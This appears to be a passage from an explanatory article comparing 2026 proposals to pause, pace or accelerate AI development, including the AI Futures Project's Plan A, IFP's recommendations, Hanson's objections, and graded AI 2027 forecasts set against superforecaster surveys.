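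Mowshowitz also doubts that embedded evaluators have received everything Amodei promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. This matters because the plan's later steps depend on somebody being able to verify what each company is doing.

### A plan for a threshold that may never come

IFP is less sure that anyone should slow AI down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good support for the view that automated research is approaching rapidly, but think it's unclear how much this will accelerate capabilities or how dangerous it will be. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing progress outweigh the downsides, partly because governments may implement it badly.

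They therefore want to prepare for pacing without starting it. Laboratories would shift resources away from risky research only if automated research crossed a danger threshold. The recommendations have to be worth adopting even if the danger never appears. Each should apply only to development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the use of existing AI as little as possible. It should also avoid penalising cautious companies and countries or giving a small group of companies control of a new regulator.

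The 23 recommendations cover seven areas, including transparency, verification technology, resilience, diplomacy and competition with China. On transparency, Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how much of their research AI does, which methods drive progress and what has gone wrong. They would make disclosure compulsory only for information about risk. The FRONTIER Act already contains some of this. It would require a developer to explain how it decides to use a new model internally and to send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas OpenAI took 12 weeks to report the Medicare breach.

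IFP expects an unprepared government to adopt policies that are worse than none. If AI disrupts people's lives and officials have no plan, political backlash could lead to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a threshold because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so developers may cross it before anyone notices. Once a model can do most AI research, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments would also have to control which models people run. The acceleration at Anthropic surprised people who study the question closely, which gives this objection some force. But a very low threshold would halt development over a danger that might be many years away.

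### The case for winning the race

The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support after Amodei's September essay. President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration wants American companies to stay ahead, expects China to race whatever the US does, and thinks that slowing down would give China the lead.

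Unlike people who regard AI as an ordinary product, Trump and the AI Futures Project both think that powerful AI could decide which country dominates. Both also expect a race unless governments agree otherwise. The AI Futures Project doubts that the winner could control what it had built, a problem the president's slogan doesn't mention. His administration has not ruled out all cooperation, though. In September it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

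Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay did not help the case for a joint slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The hostility is not surprising, because Amodei had called for tighter chip controls as well as cooperation.

In *The AI Future*, the Cato Institute argues for light rules and recommends that governments adjust policy step by step while respecting individual rights. It rejects predictions of both certain doom and endless prosperity. Londoño sees a real desire for heavy regulation among members of the new Congress, but he expects lighter rules because of Trump's veto. That expectation could change with the presidency in January 2029.

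Some technology investors want faster progress than this. Marc Andreessen, for example, has argued since 2023 for building AI as quickly as possible. Accelerationists dismissed *AI 2040* because they reject its premise that superintelligence would be very dangerous. Alexander replies that even the slowed progress in Plan A is much faster than the fast progress its critics imagine. The plan has economic growth of over 100% a year in the 2030s, compared with the 10% or more that economists might hope for. He concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI is on course for only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

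The two sides disagree mainly about how powerful AI will become and how soon. Alexander wants to slow AI down because he expects it to become overwhelmingly powerful within a few years. Many people who want to speed it up, or leave it alone, expect it to be more like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect change over decades, oppose strict limits for similar reasons. If the two sides agreed on how powerful unregulated AI would be in 2032, they would disagree much less about policy, although Trump's position shows that some disagreement would remain.

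### The fear of rules that never end

On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objects that restrictions on AI could last a very long time if they continue for as long as regulators say they are worried. He finds the word "pause" misleading because it suggests that researchers will soon solve the problem of controlling AI and governments will then relax the rules. He expects no such breakthrough soon.

His doubts also come from the history of regulation. He thinks regulation works best against harms that people have already seen, in industries that change slowly, while AI regulation would address broad fears about a technology that may transform society. He also argues that agencies tend to widen their own scope and that there is no clear line between AI and other software.

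Parts of Hanson's argument apply better to some proposals than to others. Scher and colleagues want restrictions that could last for decades, and they accept that worldwide enforcement, which also worries Hanson, is essential. By contrast, Plan A has a schedule, and a waiting period delays each model by a fixed time. The incidents of 2026 also gave regulators concrete, though small, harms to work from. Hanson grants that a severe enough danger can justify unreliable and costly measures, so for him the key question is how likely powerful AIs are to escape control and act together.

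None of these people forecasts lasting heavy regulation as the default outcome. Pethokoukis, who opposes it, comes closest to taking the possibility seriously. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (May 2026), he accepted that Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the political debate but thought the right policy was still the same. Five weeks later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two models, which for a time came very close to the requirement for federal permission he had warned about.

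Pethokoukis had long doubted that governments would do much to delay AI. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he lists his reasons, including his experience following attempts to regulate social media, AI's enormous potential, political polarisation, the Trump administration's inability to manage a major governance effort, and competition with China. By late July he had written that fear of self-improving AI might cause a slowdown after all. His original reasons have held up fairly well so far. The US still has no binding federal law that limits AI development, and the slowdown that has happened came from AI companies.

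Some supporters of regulation also fear stagnation. Alexander says that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets. He thinks that blocking a little progress causes avoidable poverty and death, and that blocking a lot can trap a civilisation in pessimism. He supports Plan A because it is meant to bring rapid progress in medicine and the economy while delaying superintelligence.

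### The positions compared

The table includes a date or probability only where someone has stated one.

| Who | What they want | What they expect by default | Expected effect of their policy on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A pause, then a verified US–China deal | AI able to replace human AI researchers, probably in 2027; Kokotajlo thinks loss of control more likely than not | Superintelligence around 2040 |
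| Scher and colleagues | A global halt, for decades if necessary | Developers build superintelligence before they can align it | Frontier training stops; use of existing models continues |
| Signatories of the 2025 statement | A ban until scientists and the public accept superintelligence | No shared forecast | Work on superintelligence stops |
| Amodei | Evaluators, waiting periods and coordination, with no halt | AI agents could do very large damage 6–12 months after September 2026 | Perhaps a year or two more before critical capabilities; progress still fast |
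| Fist and colleagues | Preparation now; pacing only beyond a threshold | More automated research, with uncertain effects; possible backlash | No slowdown at first; later, slower risky research and faster use |
| Trump administration | An American lead | A race that one country wins | Fewer limits keep the US ahead |
| Londoño | Light federal rules | A Congress that wants heavy rules but faces a veto | Innovation continues |
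| Hanson | No global pause | No dramatic gains soon in controlling AI | Avoids restrictions that could last indefinitely |
| Pethokoukis | Continued progress without government permission | Little delay from government, though a slowdown is possible | Faster progress than under a permission system |

The AI Futures Project and Amodei give dates for the outcomes they fear, while none of the supporters of deployment in the table does. Dates make forecasts easier to prove wrong but don't make them more accurate.

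### What a written scenario can test

*AI 2027* convinced many readers because it explained how one event would lead to another. Kokotajlo recommends the same exercise for policies, which he calls "scenario scrutiny". People write out month by month what would happen if a government adopted their plan, and often find that the plan wouldn't work. He told Lawfare that people who expect society to muddle through should also write out how that would happen.

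Plan A assumes that the US makes only good decisions, but it requires all other countries to behave realistically and cheat when cheating would benefit them. The scenario can therefore test whether China would accept the deal and whether inspectors would catch violations, but not how likely the US is to act so wisely. A reader of *AI 2040* also pointed out that it lacks a branch in which an American government that feared the AI companies took them over.

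Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to examine but less likely to come true. Lifland describes this trade-off in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) and says the group aimed for the most plausible scenario it could write at that level of detail. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. A reader who finds each step convincing may therefore greatly overestimate the likelihood of the whole scenario.

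Writing several scenarios reduces this danger. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five, which differ in whether AI quickly automates its own research and whether one actor or many control development. Each scenario has two endings. A government can compare policies across all ten endings and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them, without first deciding which ending is most likely.

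### "AI 2027" after 20 months

*AI 2027* included enough numbers for its authors to grade its predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take 49 months and arrive in mid-2029. By August the group put the pace at 70 to 90%.

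The story's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", was very accurate. Its account of the middle of the year was less so. In that part, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects and made compute a high priority, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges that this does not seem to have happened. The story's estimate that China would be about six months behind was roughly right. Security at the leading American laboratories was weaker than in the story. The biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which did not rise at all in the survey the group had chosen, although the group suspects that the survey was a poor measure. The group graded its own work, so its marks may be somewhat generous, but it published the misses too.

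Their forecasts for the following years have moved back and forth. The first four rows below refer to an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The last row refers to a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

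| When | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario in *AI 2027* | Early 2027 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | *AI 2027*, adjusted to 75% of its pace | Mid-2027 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the latest update | Probably 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's change of mind in the spring. The date in the original story was never everyone's central estimate. It was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, but his forecast had moved later by publication, and Lifland's median for a similar milestone was 2030. News reports in January about a postponed "doom timeline" therefore exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds.

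In August the group was using three methods to predict when the automated coder would arrive. One extrapolated METR's time horizon, and another extrapolated the leading company's revenue. The third, which the group preferred, used the speedup that AI gives software engineers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made engineers twice as productive, that the gain above normal productivity doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, this simple version predicts an automated coder in the spring of 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which reassured the group somewhat, though the same people chose the inputs for all of them.

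The November forecast relies heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine METR's estimate that progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before with its guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. That puts AI's contribution at a speedup of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), a level that *AI 2027* did not reach until five months later. The result is sensitive to the estimate of overall speedup. METR would not be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which at the same 80% share would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6.

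Progress was behind the scenario on the August measures and ahead of it on this one. These results don't contradict each other, because the August result averages many indicators and this one covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. But a forecast that moves by more than a year within a few months, in either direction, is a weak basis for a law that depends on a particular date.

### What outside forecasters expect

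Forecasters who are not arguing for a particular scenario expect slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI beats strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
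| When AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

All the forecasts are medians. For the first question, AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every such occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that it has. The median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

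If these experts are right, superintelligence in 2040 would be remarkably early, and Plan A would describe an acceleration instead of a delay. The comparison is not exact, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts exclude any deliberate slowdown, while the experts could allow for one. The milestones also differ, since AI could automate AI research long before it beats lawyers, doctors and managers at everything they do on a computer. The AI Futures Project expects the second milestone to follow quickly because automated researchers would soon improve AI at other work. An expert who thinks that data, experiments or ordinary institutions would slow AI down could accept automated research in 2027 and still forecast 2050 for the second milestone.

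Early results suggest that the panel may be too cautious about software tasks. Its members thought the longest task AI can complete with 80% success would grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to those predictions with more than seven months of the year left. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings away. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, AI would reach it in early 2027, a year or more before the superforecasters' median and about three years before the experts'. At the faster recent rates, AI would reach it by the end of 2026. The median of 2050 for whole professions could still be right even if the panel underestimated progress on a software benchmark.

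The forecasters are also raising their estimates of AI's importance. The survey asked how AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humanity. Electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor make, is therefore the most likely single outcome. But the two higher levels also add up to 35%, so the experts consider a much more radical change equally likely. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and their average had risen about twice as much as the experts' since the summer of 2025.
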